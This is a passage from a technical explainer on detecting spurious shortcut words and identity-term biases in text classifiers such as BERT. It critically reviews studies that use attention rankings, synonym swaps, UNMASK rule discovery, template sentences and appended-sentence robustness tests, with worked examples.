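Wang and Culotta tried to answer that question automatically. For every sentence that contains a word, they search the data for the most similar context without it, comparing BERT embeddings of the five words on either side. With labels of +1 and −1, the word's estimated effect is

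effect(w) = average over sentences s containing w of [label(s) − label(match of s)]

For instance, "it's refreshing to see a movie that" comes from a positive sentence and its match, "it's rare to see a movie that", comes from a negative one, so the pair contributes 2 to the average for "refreshing". The phrase "smoothly under the direction of spielberg" has the match "it works under the direction of kevin". Both come from positive sentences, so the pair contributes 0.

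This requires no new labels for the sentences, but it can mislead. "It's rare to see a movie that" could continue with praise or with a complaint, and the label may depend on the part outside the ten-word window. The data also often lacks good matches. Wang and Culotta therefore label a few hundred words by hand and train a second classifier to recognise spurious words from the effect, the similarity of the matches and several other features.

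They report its performance as AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen spurious word a higher spuriousness score than a randomly chosen genuine one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUC was 0.776 for film sentences and ranged from 0.657 to 0.823 across four datasets of reviews and toxic comments. When they trained it on words from one dataset and applied it to another, the AUC was still 0.699 to 0.744.

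These scores are high enough to sort hundreds of words so that people can check the most doubtful ones first. They are too low to judge a single word, because an AUC of 0.776 means the classifier misorders about 22% of pairs made up of one shortcut and one genuine word. Two human annotators agreed on 96% of the words. For a list of twenty words, asking people is simpler.

### Comparing datasets and trying synonyms

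Wang and colleagues look for shortcuts with two tests, one that compares datasets and one that substitutes synonyms. The procedure has three steps:

1. Score every word by the attention it receives, with the penalty for rare words, and take the highest-scoring ones.
2. Run the same classifier on a second dataset for the same task. Rescale each dataset's scores to run from 0 to 1, and subtract the second score from the first. Words with a large difference go on the list of suspects.
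3. Replace each suspect with its synonyms in every sentence that contains it, and compare the classifier's accuracy before and after. Drop the suspects for which accuracy hardly changes.

The second step assumes that genuine cues work in every domain. "Great" might score 0.95 on film reviews and 0.93 on restaurant reviews, a difference of only 0.02, while "Spielberg" might score 0.90 and 0.30, a difference of 0.60. But the scores for "delicious" would also differ widely between restaurant and film reviews, even though the word is a good reason to call a restaurant review positive.

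The third step is meant to remove such words. A classifier that has learned what "delicious" means should respond the same way to "tasty", but one that uses a shortcut may depend on the exact word. In one kitchen review, replacing "bread" with "loaf" turned a negative prediction into a positive one. In another review, replacing "iPhone" with "ipod" did the opposite.

Wang and colleagues compared SST-2 with Yelp restaurant reviews, and the kitchen reviews with electronics reviews. The table gives the share of the top 50 words that annotators judged to be shortcuts after each step.

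| Dataset | Important words | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| Yelp | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Amazon Kitchen | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most of the improvement on SST-2 and Yelp came from the synonyms. Even so, annotators judged that 34 of the 50 words on the final SST-2 list were not shortcuts. Precision was only slightly higher among the top ten words, at 0.40 for SST-2 and 0.60 for Yelp. Replacing attention with Integrated Gradients changed little, giving a precision of 0.34 for SST-2 and 0.60 for Yelp among the top 50.

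#### What the annotators judged

The precision figures depend on the question that three crowd workers answered for each word: "does the word determine the sentiment in the sentence". The workers saw several sample sentences and gave the answer that held for most of them. Their agreement was good, with an intraclass correlation of 0.72. In a test with 25 words, Wang and colleagues showed annotators every sentence containing the word instead of five samples, and 84% of the answers stayed the same.

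But the question is only about the sentence. "Utensil" doesn't determine the sentiment of a kitchen review, whether or not the classifier uses it. Annotators would probably say the same about almost any noun in the reviews, so a random list of nouns might also reach a precision close to 1.00. Wang and colleagues report no such baseline. The evidence that the classifier uses these words comes only from the attention scores and the synonym test.

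Under this question, words that matter only in context also count as shortcuts. The confirmed shortcuts for Yelp include "cannot" and "watering". "Cannot" rarely determines the sentiment by itself, but it is essential in "I cannot recommend this place". "Watering" may well come from "mouth watering", which is a compliment. Masking these words would remove useful information.

#### What the second dataset has to lack

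Comparing datasets works only if the second one lacks the artefact. If a shop collected its toy reviews and its electronics reviews in the same biased way, "Christmas" would score high on both and not be flagged as a possible shortcut. SNLI and MNLI, for example, both have the negation artefact. Ravuru and Srivastava raise this objection, and they think comparison datasets are rarely free of the pattern when the bias comes from a shared way of annotating.

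A word's score can differ greatly between datasets even if the classifier treats the word the same way in both, because the score includes a penalty for rare words. With λ = 6, the penalty is 0.87 points for a word that occurs 1,000 times and 3.35 for one that occurs five times. "Pyrex" would therefore score much lower on electronics reviews than on kitchen reviews even if it got the same attention in both. Comparing scores partly picks out words that are typical of one product category, which may be why so many brand names appear on the kitchen list.

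#### What synonyms can miss

Replacing a word with a synonym tests whether the classifier depends on one form of the word, but a shortcut can involve a whole idea. Suppose a classifier has learned that holiday presents mean spam. It will probably treat "Xmas" like "Christmas", so its accuracy won't change and the procedure will mistake "Christmas" for a genuine cue and drop it. Replacing "Christmas" with "birthday" would be a better test, because "birthday" is the same type of word with a different meaning, and the swap shouldn't change the label.

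A change in accuracy is also a poor measure of reliance. If a replacement makes ten correct predictions wrong and ten wrong predictions correct, accuracy stays the same even though twenty predictions changed. Counting changed predictions avoids this problem.

### Proposing patterns and testing them on the model

*UNMASK*, which Ravuru and Srivastava released in August 2026, requires neither a second dataset nor a word ranking. It uses language models to suggest suspicious patterns and to edit the examples. On MNLI, it worked as follows:

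1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, read 5,000 examples in batches of 40, without their labels. It could propose up to five surface patterns per batch, each with a line of code that returns true or false for any example. This produced 625 candidates.
2. Qwen3-32B, from a different developer, checked whether the code matched the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty code. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
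3. For every rule and label, Fisher's exact test checked whether they occurred together more often than chance would explain. A rule had to pass on 70% of the examples and again on the remaining 30%, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 both times. A score that combined the odds ratio, coverage and precision then selected ten rules.
4. A screen looked at examples in which the rule was true but the correct label was a different one. For a negation rule, these are pairs that contain "not" but aren't contradictions. If the classifier predicted "contradiction" more often there than when the rule was false, the rule passed.
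5. GPT-4o edited examples so that the rule became false but the correct label stayed the same. Code checked the rule, and Qwen3-32B judged the label without seeing what it was supposed to be. The classifier counted as relying on the pattern if its probability for the associated label fell by more than 3 points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

Unlike a word list, the executable rules can describe relations between sentences. Three of the ten rules measured how many words the two sentences shared, and one checked whether the second sentence was more than one and a half times as long as the first. The rules also make counting easy, since the code gives the same answer every time.

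All ten rules passed the screen on both BERT and RoBERTa. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and these were the same in three training runs. The table shows some of the rules, and the drop in probability it lists appears to be for BERT.

| Rule | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | Drop (points) | Confirmed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | entailment | 3.49 | 106 | 15.0 | both |
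| Negation word in the hypothesis | contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | 7.9 | both |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | 6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | 7.4 | neither |

(Ravuru and Srivastava's introduction attributes the odds ratio of 2.86 to "never" alone, but their results give it for a rule that covers 21 negation words.)

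#### How convincing the verdicts are

The evidence that the models ignore the strong correlation in the last row is weak, so "undecided" seems a fairer verdict. The drop of 7.4 points is larger than the one for the "no" or "none" rule, which passed. The last rule failed because only 27 edited pairs were available, too few to rule out chance. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate that a test of this size had a power of just 0.34, though they still think the models don't use the pattern.

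A different weakness of the positive results is that some edits may have changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 100 accepted edits from two tasks and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from MNLI. The other five MNLI edits were borderline cases, such as a "never" softened to "rarely", which can turn a contradiction into a neutral pair. A good classifier should lower its probability for "contradiction" in such cases. If that probability fell by 80 points in one pair out of ten and not at all in the others, the average drop would be 8 points, about the same as the drop measured for negation.

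Both models were tested on the same edits, but on the "no" or "none" rule, BERT's predictions changed while RoBERTa's barely changed on average. If the edits had simply changed the correct labels, RoBERTa's predictions should have changed too, so label changes can't explain everything.

The edits also don't always remove the idea behind a rule. In one example, the hypothesis is that no temple in Nepal, Hindu or Buddhist, can be a pagoda, "because no one knows this construction style". The edited version reads that they "cannot use the pagoda form because this construction style is unknown". This is just as negative, but the code accepts it because "cannot" isn't one of its 21 negation words, though "can't" is. A drop in probability after such an edit shows that the classifier depends on particular words, but may understate how much it depends on negation in general.

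Many edits also removed several patterns at once, which an analyst testing a single word can avoid by changing only that word.

#### Sentiment and toxicity

On sentiment data, the edits confirmed none of the rules. *UNMASK* selected ten rules for SST-2 and ten for IMDB, all based on words like "excellent" or "stupid". Five of the SST-2 rules and eight of the IMDB rules occurred often enough to test. Removing them changed BERT's probabilities by an average of 0.26 points on SST-2 and 0.67 points on IMDB.

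Ravuru and Srivastava give two explanations for this that are hard to reconcile. They write in the main text that sentiment words are part of what the task measures, but in the appendix that the models have learned to ignore these correlations. A classifier that ignored "excellent", "stupid" and all similar words would have trouble reaching its 92% accuracy on IMDB. More likely, the edited reviews still contained other signs of the same sentiment, so losing one didn't change the prediction. A null result here means the classifier doesn't depend on that word alone. These experiments also used only one model and one training run.

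None of the ten IMDB rules involves numerical ratings such as "3 out of 10", although BERT is known to use them. A line of code could detect a low rating, so either GPT-4o never proposed such a rule or the rule scored too low to make the top ten. A dataset may therefore still contain shortcuts even if *UNMASK* finds none.

In toxicity detection, Wang and Culotta count "idiot" and "stupid" as genuine signs of a toxic comment, whereas *UNMASK* lists derogatory terms, including these two, among its spurious patterns. Removing those terms had the largest effect of any pattern on that dataset, about 67 points. Both classifications are defensible, because an insult usually is a good reason to call a comment toxic, but a comment can also quote an insult or object to it. Whether a model's reliance on such a word is a flaw therefore depends on what the label should mean.

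#### Preference data for language models

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the discovery and correlation tests to RewardBench2, a benchmark of human preferences between answers from language models. Developers use it to evaluate reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. This goes beyond BERT-era classification because the rules are used to find patterns in people's choices between answers.

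In the benchmark's part on staying on topic, answers of more than 300 words were much more likely to be rejected (odds ratio 6.39). In the mathematics part, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" was associated with the chosen answer (odds ratio 22.7). In the safety part, so was a refusal phrase in reply to a request for personal information (odds ratio 161). This last pattern may not be an artefact, since refusing such a request is often right.

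Ravuru and Srivastava didn't test any reward model on these patterns, so their results are correlations in the data. In the part about following precise instructions, none of the 95 candidate rules passed. This could mean that there is no surface pattern, or that there is one the rules can't express. Patterns of topic, style or meaning are hard to write as a line of code in any task.

One full run of the method on MNLI cost about $10 in language-model fees, mostly for the edits. With GPT-4o replaced by gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download, the discovery stage cost about $3. gpt-oss-120b proposed nine of the original ten rules, though not all nine ranked in its own top ten.

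### A decision procedure for one word

An analyst who already has a ranking can skip the search for patterns and test the suspicious word directly:

1. Write down what the label is supposed to mean. Then ask two people, for about twenty documents, whether changing only this word could change the correct label. Don't show them the classifier's predictions.
2. Count the word in each class, and check whether the correlation persists in data from another source, or within one part of the same data, such as a single month.
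3. If the word should be irrelevant, replace it in every test document that contains it. Use several words of the same type, not only synonyms. Count the changed predictions, and make a harmless replacement elsewhere for comparison.
4. If the word matters in some contexts, leave it in place. Collect documents in which the correct label is the opposite of what the word suggests, and compare the error rate with that on similar documents without the word.

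Suppose "Christmas" ranks high in a spam filter for toy reviews, and the labels record whether someone paid for each review. Replacing "Christmas" with "birthday" can't change whether someone paid, and both readers agree, so the word should be irrelevant as defined in the third step.

The test set contains 200 reviews with "Christmas", and 60% of them are spam, compared with 30% of all reviews. Among December reviews, however, 62% are spam whether or not they contain the word. "Christmas" therefore doesn't help predict spam once the month is known, which suggests that whoever assembled the data took too much of the spam from December.

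The analyst then replaces the word in all 200 reviews:

| Replacement for "Christmas" | Average spam probability (0.64 before) | Changed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Xmas | 0.63 | 4 |
| Easter | 0.52 | 36 |
| birthday | 0.49 | 42 |

Replacing "niece" with "nephew" in 200 other reviews changes three predictions. The filter clearly relies on "Christmas", which is a shortcut. If the analyst had tried only "Xmas" as a replacement, they would have missed it. Accuracy would also have been a poor guide, because it falls by only two percentage points with "birthday". Of the 42 predictions that changed, 23 were right before and 19 were wrong.

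Suppose instead that "Christmas" were still more common in spam among December reviews because paid reviewers like to mention presents. The word would then be weak but real evidence of spam, even though replacing it wouldn't change whether someone paid for the review. Whether the filter should use the word depends on how the filter will be deployed. The correlation may disappear once spammers change their wording, and the filter would flag reviews from customers who did buy Christmas presents.

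For "not" in MNLI, the analyst skips the replacements, because changing the word often changes the correct label, and instead looks at pairs that contain a negation but aren't contradictions. Ravuru and Srivastava's BERT model correctly classified 62% of the 87 neutral pairs with a negation in one of the MNLI test sets, compared with about 85% of all pairs in that set. A comparison with neutral pairs that have no negation would be fairer, since neutral pairs may be harder in general. Still, together with the screen and the edits, the result suggests that the model gives the word too much weight. Deleting "not" would be the wrong remedy, because the model can't recognise many real contradictions without it.

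## Finding biases towards groups and phrases

An analyst can test a suspicious word only after noticing it. Biases towards groups of people are easy to miss because the words that name these groups are often too rare to make a top-twenty list, even if they have a large effect in the few documents that contain them.

### How a neutral word becomes a trigger

The best-known case comes from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a convolutional network trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which human raters had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Early versions gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man".

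The raters had judged whole comments, not words. But some of the words that name groups were much more common in the toxic comments than elsewhere:

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.50% | 6.0 |
| queer | 0.30% | 0.06% | 5.0 |
| homosexual | 0.80% | 0.20% | 4.0 |
| lesbian | 0.10% | 0.04% | 2.5 |
| muslim | 0.20% | 0.10% | 2.0 |
| black | 0.70% | 0.60% | 1.2 |
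| atheist | 0.09% | 0.10% | 0.9 |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.3 |

About 9.6% of all comments are toxic. Multiplying this by the ratio for a term gives the share of comments containing that term that are toxic, which is about 58% for "gay". *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2020) reports that 57.4% of the 868 comments with "gay" in the released dataset are toxic.

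Suppose a classifier treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. "Gay" then multiplies the odds that a comment is toxic by

(0.574/0.426) / (0.096/0.904) ≈ 12.7

Adding "gay" to a comment with a toxicity probability of 20% raises the probability to 76%. A network that reads words in context could learn to separate insults from ordinary uses, but Dixon and colleagues point out that training with too few examples doesn't push it to do so. Only about 370 of the 868 comments were non-toxic. Toxic comments also tend to be short, so "I am a gay man" resembles them in both length and vocabulary.

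It isn't clear how the imbalance arose. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias* (2019) lists three possible sources of this kind of bias: who uses the website, the prejudices of the people labelling the comments, and the way researchers choose comments to label. Zhang and colleagues treat the imbalance as a selection problem and assume that in ideal data, comments about every group would be toxic equally often. On that assumption, a toxic comment containing "gay" was 12.7 times as likely to enter the dataset as a non-toxic one. But vandals on Wikipedia may use "gay" as an insult more often than editors discuss gay people. In that case, even a classifier trained on a random sample would learn the same bad rule.

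Counting words can also miss a bias. "Bisexual" was less common in toxic comments than in others, and it appeared in only about 38 training comments. Yet when Dixon and colleagues tested the network on harmless sentences about 51 groups, "bisexual" seems to have had the second-highest rate of false alarms, after "queer", assuming their chart runs from highest to lowest. The network may have carried over what it learned from "gay" and "lesbian", which appear in similar contexts.

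### Inserting and masking single words

Ebert and colleagues measured how a BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia comments responds to single words. They compared three lists:

- 13 identity terms from Dixon and colleagues, including the eight in the table above
- the ten words with the highest PMI with the toxic class
- the ten words with the highest aggregated salience, meaning their explanation scores averaged over all the toxic training comments, with only the five top-scoring words of each comment counted

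Words on the second and third lists had to occur at least 20 times in the training data.

In the first test, they inserted each word at a random position in 10,000 non-toxic comments and computed

change(S) = 1/(m|S|) · Σ Σ [p(xᵢ with s) − p(xᵢ)]

where S is the list, s is a word on it, m is the number of comments, and p is the probability that the comment is toxic. In the second test, they took 8,858 toxic comments and replaced every occurrence of a listed word with BERT's mask token. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations across the words of each list.

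| List | Rise after insertion | Fall after masking |
|---|---|---|
| Identity terms | 0.06 (0.08) | 0.12 (0.15) |
| Highest PMI | 0.31 (0.19) | 0.22 (0.10) |
| Aggregated salience | 0.41 (0.08) | 0.34 (0.08) |

Ebert and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't seem sensitive to the list of identity terms. This may be true of the list as a whole, but the model could still react strongly to one term with an average of 0.06. If "gay" raised the probability by 0.34 and the other twelve terms raised it by 0.04 each, the mean and standard deviation would match the reported ones. The list also includes terms such as "atheist" that never had a strong association with toxicity. A sentence objecting to disrespect towards gay people also got a high toxicity score, so at least one term is probably worth examining individually.

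The probability scale also makes the effect look small. Most non-toxic comments probably start with a probability close to zero, and a word that multiplies the odds by 12.7 raises a probability of 1% to only 11%. The same word would push a borderline comment well over the threshold. An analyst should therefore report the change for each term separately and the number of comments whose predicted class changed.

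The salience list consists of swear words and insults, including "stupid" and "idiot", which are usually genuine cues, so the figure of 0.41 doesn't mean that the classifier has a larger bias against some other group. The result supports the ranking method, which was better than PMI at finding words that strongly affect the classifier. But we can't measure bias by comparing identity terms with insults. Neutral words such as "tall" or "Canadian", which Ebert and colleagues didn't test, would be a better comparison. If inserting those words changed nothing, even 0.06 would be a sign of bias.

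Masking is harder to interpret. If someone writes that they hate all Muslims, hiding "Muslims" makes the comment less clearly hateful, so even a good classifier might lower its score. The fall of 0.12 for identity terms mixes this legitimate effect with any bias. It may also rest on few comments, as Ebert and colleagues count 55 occurrences for this list. That count is hard to reconcile with the 487 test comments that contain "gay", unless it is an average per term.

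### Why group terms miss the cut

None of the 13 identity terms made the top ten for aggregated salience. This is partly due to the aggregation function, which averages over all toxic comments, including those that don't contain the word. A word's score is therefore roughly

share of toxic comments with the word · its average score in those comments

"Queer" appears in 0.3% of the toxic comments. Even if it got the maximum score of 1 every time, its overall score would be only 0.003. An insult that appears in 5% of toxic comments with an average score of 0.2 would get an overall score of 0.01, more than three times as high.

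Wang and colleagues' penalty for rare words has a similar effect. Dividing each word's score by its number of occurrences avoids the problem, but then words that scored highly once by chance can outrank group terms. A bias towards one group may also be split between "gay", "lesbian", "queer", "homosexual" and "LGBT", none of which ranks high enough alone. An analyst can partly fix this by adding up the scores for a group's terms before ranking, though this may hide a bias that affects only one term.

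Group terms do sometimes reach the top. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, trained BERT on 24,353 posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech. They explained its predictions with Sampling and Occlusion, which scores a word or phrase p as

φ(p) = average over sampled contexts of [s(x) − s(x without p)]

Here s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "non-hate". A language model repeatedly rewrites the words around p, and each time the method measures how much s changes when padding replaces p. This separates p's effect from that of its immediate context.

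Kennedy and colleagues averaged the scores for each word over the test posts. Nine of the top 20 words were slurs, but seven others simply referred to groups or religions: "mosques", "jews", "islam", "homosexuality", "muhammad", "mexican" and "muslim". Only "mosques" and "jews" were in the top ten, so a top-ten list would have made the bias look much narrower.

The list also contained "nihon", "niro" and "nitrous", which have nothing to do with hate speech but start with the same two letters as a racial slur that appears on the list in several forms. If BERT splits these words into pieces, the classifier may have been reacting to a first piece they share with the slur. An analyst who dismissed them as noise might miss a real weakness.

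To test whether group terms caused the classifier's mistakes, Kennedy and colleagues collected 12,500 *New York Times* articles containing a balanced sample of 25 such terms. They assumed that the articles contained no hate speech except in quotations. BERT labelled about 22% of the articles as hate speech, averaged over ten training runs. It misclassified, for example, a sentence about ethnic hatred in Africa that used "black" descriptively.

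The terms probably caused about half of these false alarms. When Kennedy and colleagues removed all 25 terms from the training posts and the articles, the classifier still flagged about 10% of the articles. Some of those errors may come from related words like "mosques", or from differences between news articles and Gab posts. Removing the terms also lowered recall on hate speech from 66.8% to 60.1%, so the terms are partly genuine cues. The classifier needs them to identify who a post is about, but it shouldn't treat a group's name as hateful.

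The size of the bias depends heavily on the training data. A BERT classifier trained on sentences from the white supremacist forum Stormfront flagged only about 8% of the articles, and removing the terms hardly changed this. But that comparison covered only 5,000 articles and 10 of the 25 terms, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the training data.

#### When a ranking supports opposite conclusions

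In the study by Ventura and colleagues, the word ranking for an LSTM toxicity classifier included "woman", "black", "white", "gay" and several politicians' surnames. They suggest that the model has learned to recognise racist and sexist comments when such terms are present, but also that models can absorb prejudice from their training data. Either interpretation could be right, and the ranking can't show which. Finding out would require testing the classifier on harmless comments that contain the same words.

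The relative score, GRI, subtracts a word's influence on the clean class, which should remove words that matter equally for both classes. But the method found a strong explanation for only 15% of clean comments, compared with 99% of toxic ones, so there was little to subtract. A high GRI for "black" may therefore reflect the shortage of explanations for clean predictions more than how the model treats the word.

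The effect may also come from a phrase. Ventura and colleagues report that, in one comment, "black" alone didn't make the classifier predict toxicity, but "black man" did. A list of single words would obscure this difference.

#### Gendered words in job biographies

Wang and colleagues had an easier case because they knew which bias to look for. They used biographies of surgeons and physicians that another team had deliberately skewed, keeping only a tenth of the female surgeons and male physicians so that gender predicted occupation well. That team had also listed words that a fair classifier should ignore, 12 of which occurred in the evaluation data.

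The top ten words for the BERT classifier were "ms.", "mrs.", "she", "her", "he", "reviews", "been", "favorite", "his" and "practices". Six of them are on the list of twelve gendered words, and nine of the twelve were in the top 50. Attention scores can therefore reveal a strong bias based on common words, but it's unclear from this result whether they would find a weaker bias or one that involves rare words, such as the name of a women's college.

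The list also includes "reviews" and "favorite", which don't obviously distinguish a surgeon from a physician. They might come from a particular type of web page, such as a directory where patients rate their doctors. If so, the biographies contain a dataset artefact as well as the planted bias.

For an audit of hiring software, attention scores have a further problem. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Pruthi and colleagues, who created the skewed biographies and found that developers can manipulate attention scores to deceive people. A company could make "she" look unimportant while its classifier still used the word. An auditor should therefore change the gendered words and see whether the predictions change, whatever the ranking looks like. (Reducing the gap between men and women is a separate task, which comes after the diagnosis.)

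### Narrowing the ranking to one group or one error

An analyst can keep swear words from outranking group terms by ranking word impact only within documents that mention a group. "Queer" can then rank highly even if it is rare in the whole dataset, and the ranking also shows which other words affect the classifier's predictions when it appears.

Ebert and colleagues similarly arranged the 487 test comments containing "gay" on a map by their top-scoring tokens. They found clusters of non-toxic comments in which "gay" appeared alongside "homosexual", "sexuality" or "LGBT". Comments that discussed sexual orientation in these neutral terms were mostly non-toxic.

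This helps a developer decide which examples to add. More encyclopaedic discussion of homosexuality would probably teach the classifier little, because it already associates that context with non-toxic comments. Sentences in which people mention being gay while talking about their families or work might be more useful. But Ebert and colleagues don't report what share of the non-toxic comments in each cluster the classifier got wrong. An analyst should count these errors before deciding which examples are missing.

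Some group terms have other meanings, so the analyst has to separate the meanings first. "Black" occurs in 1,123 comments in the Wikipedia dataset, and 13.1% of them are toxic, not far above the overall rate. Many of these comments may be about colours or black holes. If so, the toxicity rate for comments about black people could be considerably higher, and neither the overall count nor a ranking of all 1,123 comments would show it.

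#### Similar documents as explanations

The analyst can also start from a puzzling error and look for similar documents. Ebert and colleagues sampled 200 misclassified comments and found 28 whose predictions made no sense given the text. For each of the 28, they searched the training comments whose label matched the wrong prediction and retrieved the five with the most similar top-scoring tokens.

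The classifier labelled one harmless comment toxic because of the fragment "ck". Similar training comments contained obscenities broken up with spaces or punctuation, probably to get past a filter. BERT's tokeniser had left "ck" as a separate token, and the classifier had learned to treat it as a swear word. The classifier also mislabelled the sentence "dogs pee more than they poo". The comments retrieved for it used "pee" in insults and crude jokes, so the classifier had apparently learned to react to the word regardless of context.

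Ebert and colleagues found a plausible reason for 22 of the 28 errors, compared with 20 when they used similarity based on PMI, 9 with average word embeddings, and 6 with BERT's internal summary vector. They acknowledge that judging plausibility is subjective and that the difference between 22 and 20 may not be significant.

The search is also biased towards finding an explanation. For a comment wrongly classified as toxic, it covers only toxic training comments, so it will often return some that share a rude word but can't show how many non-toxic comments contain the same word. Searching both classes would help, and so would replacing "pee" with "drink" and checking whether the prediction changes.

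### Testing terms with paired sentences

For groups that rarely appear in the data, it's better to write test sentences than to wait for a ranking to reveal the bias. Dixon and colleagues inserted 51 identity terms, chosen in advance, into harmless templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and toxic ones such as "I hate all [term]". This produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. Because each term appears in the same sentences, differences in the classifier's results between terms can't come from the rest of the text.

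For each term t, one computes the false positive rate FPRₜ, the share of harmless sentences that the classifier calls toxic. A summary measure adds up the distances from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

An equivalent sum for false negatives shows whether the classifier misses abuse against some groups more often than others. Zhang and colleagues note that a useless classifier that gives every sentence the same label gets a perfect score of zero on both sums. The sums also don't show which group is affected, so the rates for individual terms should appear next to them.

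AUC can also hide a bias if the analyst computes it separately for each group. Dixon and colleagues give an invented example with comments about tall, average and short people. The classifier separates toxic from harmless comments equally well within each group, with an AUC of 0.93, but gives all the comments about short people higher scores. The AUC for the combined groups is only 0.79, because some harmless comments about short people score higher than some toxic comments about tall or average people.

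Testing each term in only one template isn't enough. Ventura and colleagues' classifier gave a politician's surname followed by "is an intellectual" a toxicity probability of 0.89, but gave the same surname followed by "is an awesome man" only 0.17. An analyst who tried only the second sentence would have found nothing wrong with the name. Automatic swaps can also produce nonsense, such as "He gives birth", so someone should read the sentences before using them.

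Real documents are still necessary because people rarely write like templates. Suppose a test set has 60 harmless comments with "lesbian", and the classifier flags 15 of them, a false alarm rate of 25%, compared with 4% for similar comments without the word. The 95% margin of error on the 25% is about 11 percentage points, so the classifier clearly treats these comments differently. With only two false alarms in eight comments, the rate would be the same but the margin would be about 30 points, and the analyst would have to find more comments or rely mainly on the paired sentences.

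The harm depends on how people use the classifier's scores. Dixon and colleagues describe a website that removes every comment above a threshold, which makes it harder to discuss topics where people would naturally use the word "gay". If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish the acceptable ones immediately, comments with "gay" appear sooner, and other writers have to wait. If the site publishes all the reviewed comments together, the bias may have no effect on the writers.

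## Turning top-ranked words into robustness tests

A word near the top of a global ranking has influenced the classifier in many documents, and it may do the same in documents that don't normally contain it. If so, someone could add the word to such a document and change the prediction without changing the correct label. A developer can test for this weakness before a spammer finds it by appending a short sentence that contains the word. Researchers have tested toxicity classifiers by inserting isolated words into comments, but whole sentences read more naturally.

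### Why one word can mislead the model on many documents

Suppose adding a sentence multiplies a review's odds of being spam by 9. With a 50% cutoff, this flips every honest review whose spam probability was between 10% and 50%, so the damage depends on both the word's strength and how many reviews lie near the boundary.

In real classifiers, a word's effect depends on its context, so the multiplier varies between documents. A high rank suggests that a word affects the prediction in many contexts, but most of those contexts come from documents the classifier already assigns to the word's class. Adding the word to documents of the opposite class is a harder test, because those documents contain real evidence for that class.

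Appending a sentence about Christmas to reviews also provides a larger sample than replacing the word "Christmas", because a developer can do it with any review, not just those that contain the word.

### Running the test

1. Pick a word from the top of the list for one class, such as "Christmas" for spam.
2. Write a short sentence with this word that shouldn't change the label of a document in the opposite class. Ask two people to confirm this, as in the decision procedure for a single word.
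3. Append the sentence to documents of the opposite class that the classifier gets right. Use documents that played no part in building the ranking.
4. Do the same with a control word in place of the top-ranked one.
5. Count the predictions that change in each case. The difference between the two counts is the effect of the word, and the control count is the effect of adding any such sentence.

It's worth repeating this with two or three different sentences, since a word may work in one and not in another.

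### The eight sentences

Mor and colleagues tried this on toy reviews and coronavirus tweets. They wrote sentences by hand using words from their top-ten lists, appended each one to all documents with the opposite label, and measured the drop in accuracy. They then swapped the top-ranked word for a similar one, or left it out, and measured the drop again.

| Class the word favours | Appended sentence | Top-ranked word | Control | Drop with top-ranked word | Drop with control |
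|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toys, non-spam | I was a bit ___ with this game's performance. | disappointed | unsatisfied | 32 | 2 |
| Toys, non-spam | It is just a ___ item. | small | usual | 60 | 8 |
| Toys, spam | This store contained ___ games. | classic | board | 52 | 0 |
| Toys, spam | That game's theme is ___. | love | animals | 44 | 6 |
| Tweets, positive | I bought ___ sanitizers. | hand | (left out) | 44 | 2 |
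| Tweets, positive | People should ___ others more. | support | back | 62 | 1 |
| Tweets, negative | People shouldn't fret over this ___. | crisis | situation | 62 | 2 |
| Tweets, negative | The pandemic affected ___ oil prices. | crude | (left out) | 57 | 7 |

The paper describes the two numbers inconsistently. The caption describes them as the average accuracy before and after the change, but the column heading and the main text describe them as drops in accuracy, one for each version of the sentence.

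Only the second description makes sense. If the numbers were accuracies, the classifier would have started at 32% in the first row and 60% in the second, even though both rows begin with the same spam reviews. The drops for the top-ranked words also average 52, close to the typical drop of about 50% reported in the main text.

The text refers to "overall accuracy", but the drops of 60% and 52% must be measured only on the altered documents. The sentence with "small" was added to spam reviews and the one with "classic" to non-spam reviews, so if the drops were shares of all the reviews, they would add up to more than 100%.

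#### How much the eight cases prove

Some of the comparisons are convincing. "I bought sanitizers" means nearly the same as "I bought hand sanitizers", yet the drop is 2 points without "hand" and 44 with it. "Back" and "support" are also close in meaning here. A classifier that responded to meaning would treat both versions of each sentence about equally.

In other rows the control changes the meaning. A game about love differs from one about animals, and "usual" doesn't mean "small". "Crisis" is gloomier than "situation", so it could reasonably make a tweet look slightly more negative, but a 60-point difference is hard to justify.

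The sentence about disappointment may also change the correct label. If the spam labels partly reflect star ratings, a complaint at the end of a glowing review is relevant evidence. But "unsatisfied" expresses the same complaint and has almost no effect, so the classifier seems to depend on the particular word.

Eight sentences are a small sample. The four lists they draw on contain 40 words, and Mor and colleagues don't say how many sentences they tried or how they chose these eight. They also didn't test random common words. We therefore can't tell how unusual a 50-point drop is, or whether words picked by counting would have done as well. They built the rankings from the test set and apparently altered the same documents, which may make the drops slightly too large.

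The results still don't look like chance, since the gap is at least 30 points in every row. They show that some top-ranked words are serious weaknesses, but not what share are.

### Choosing control words

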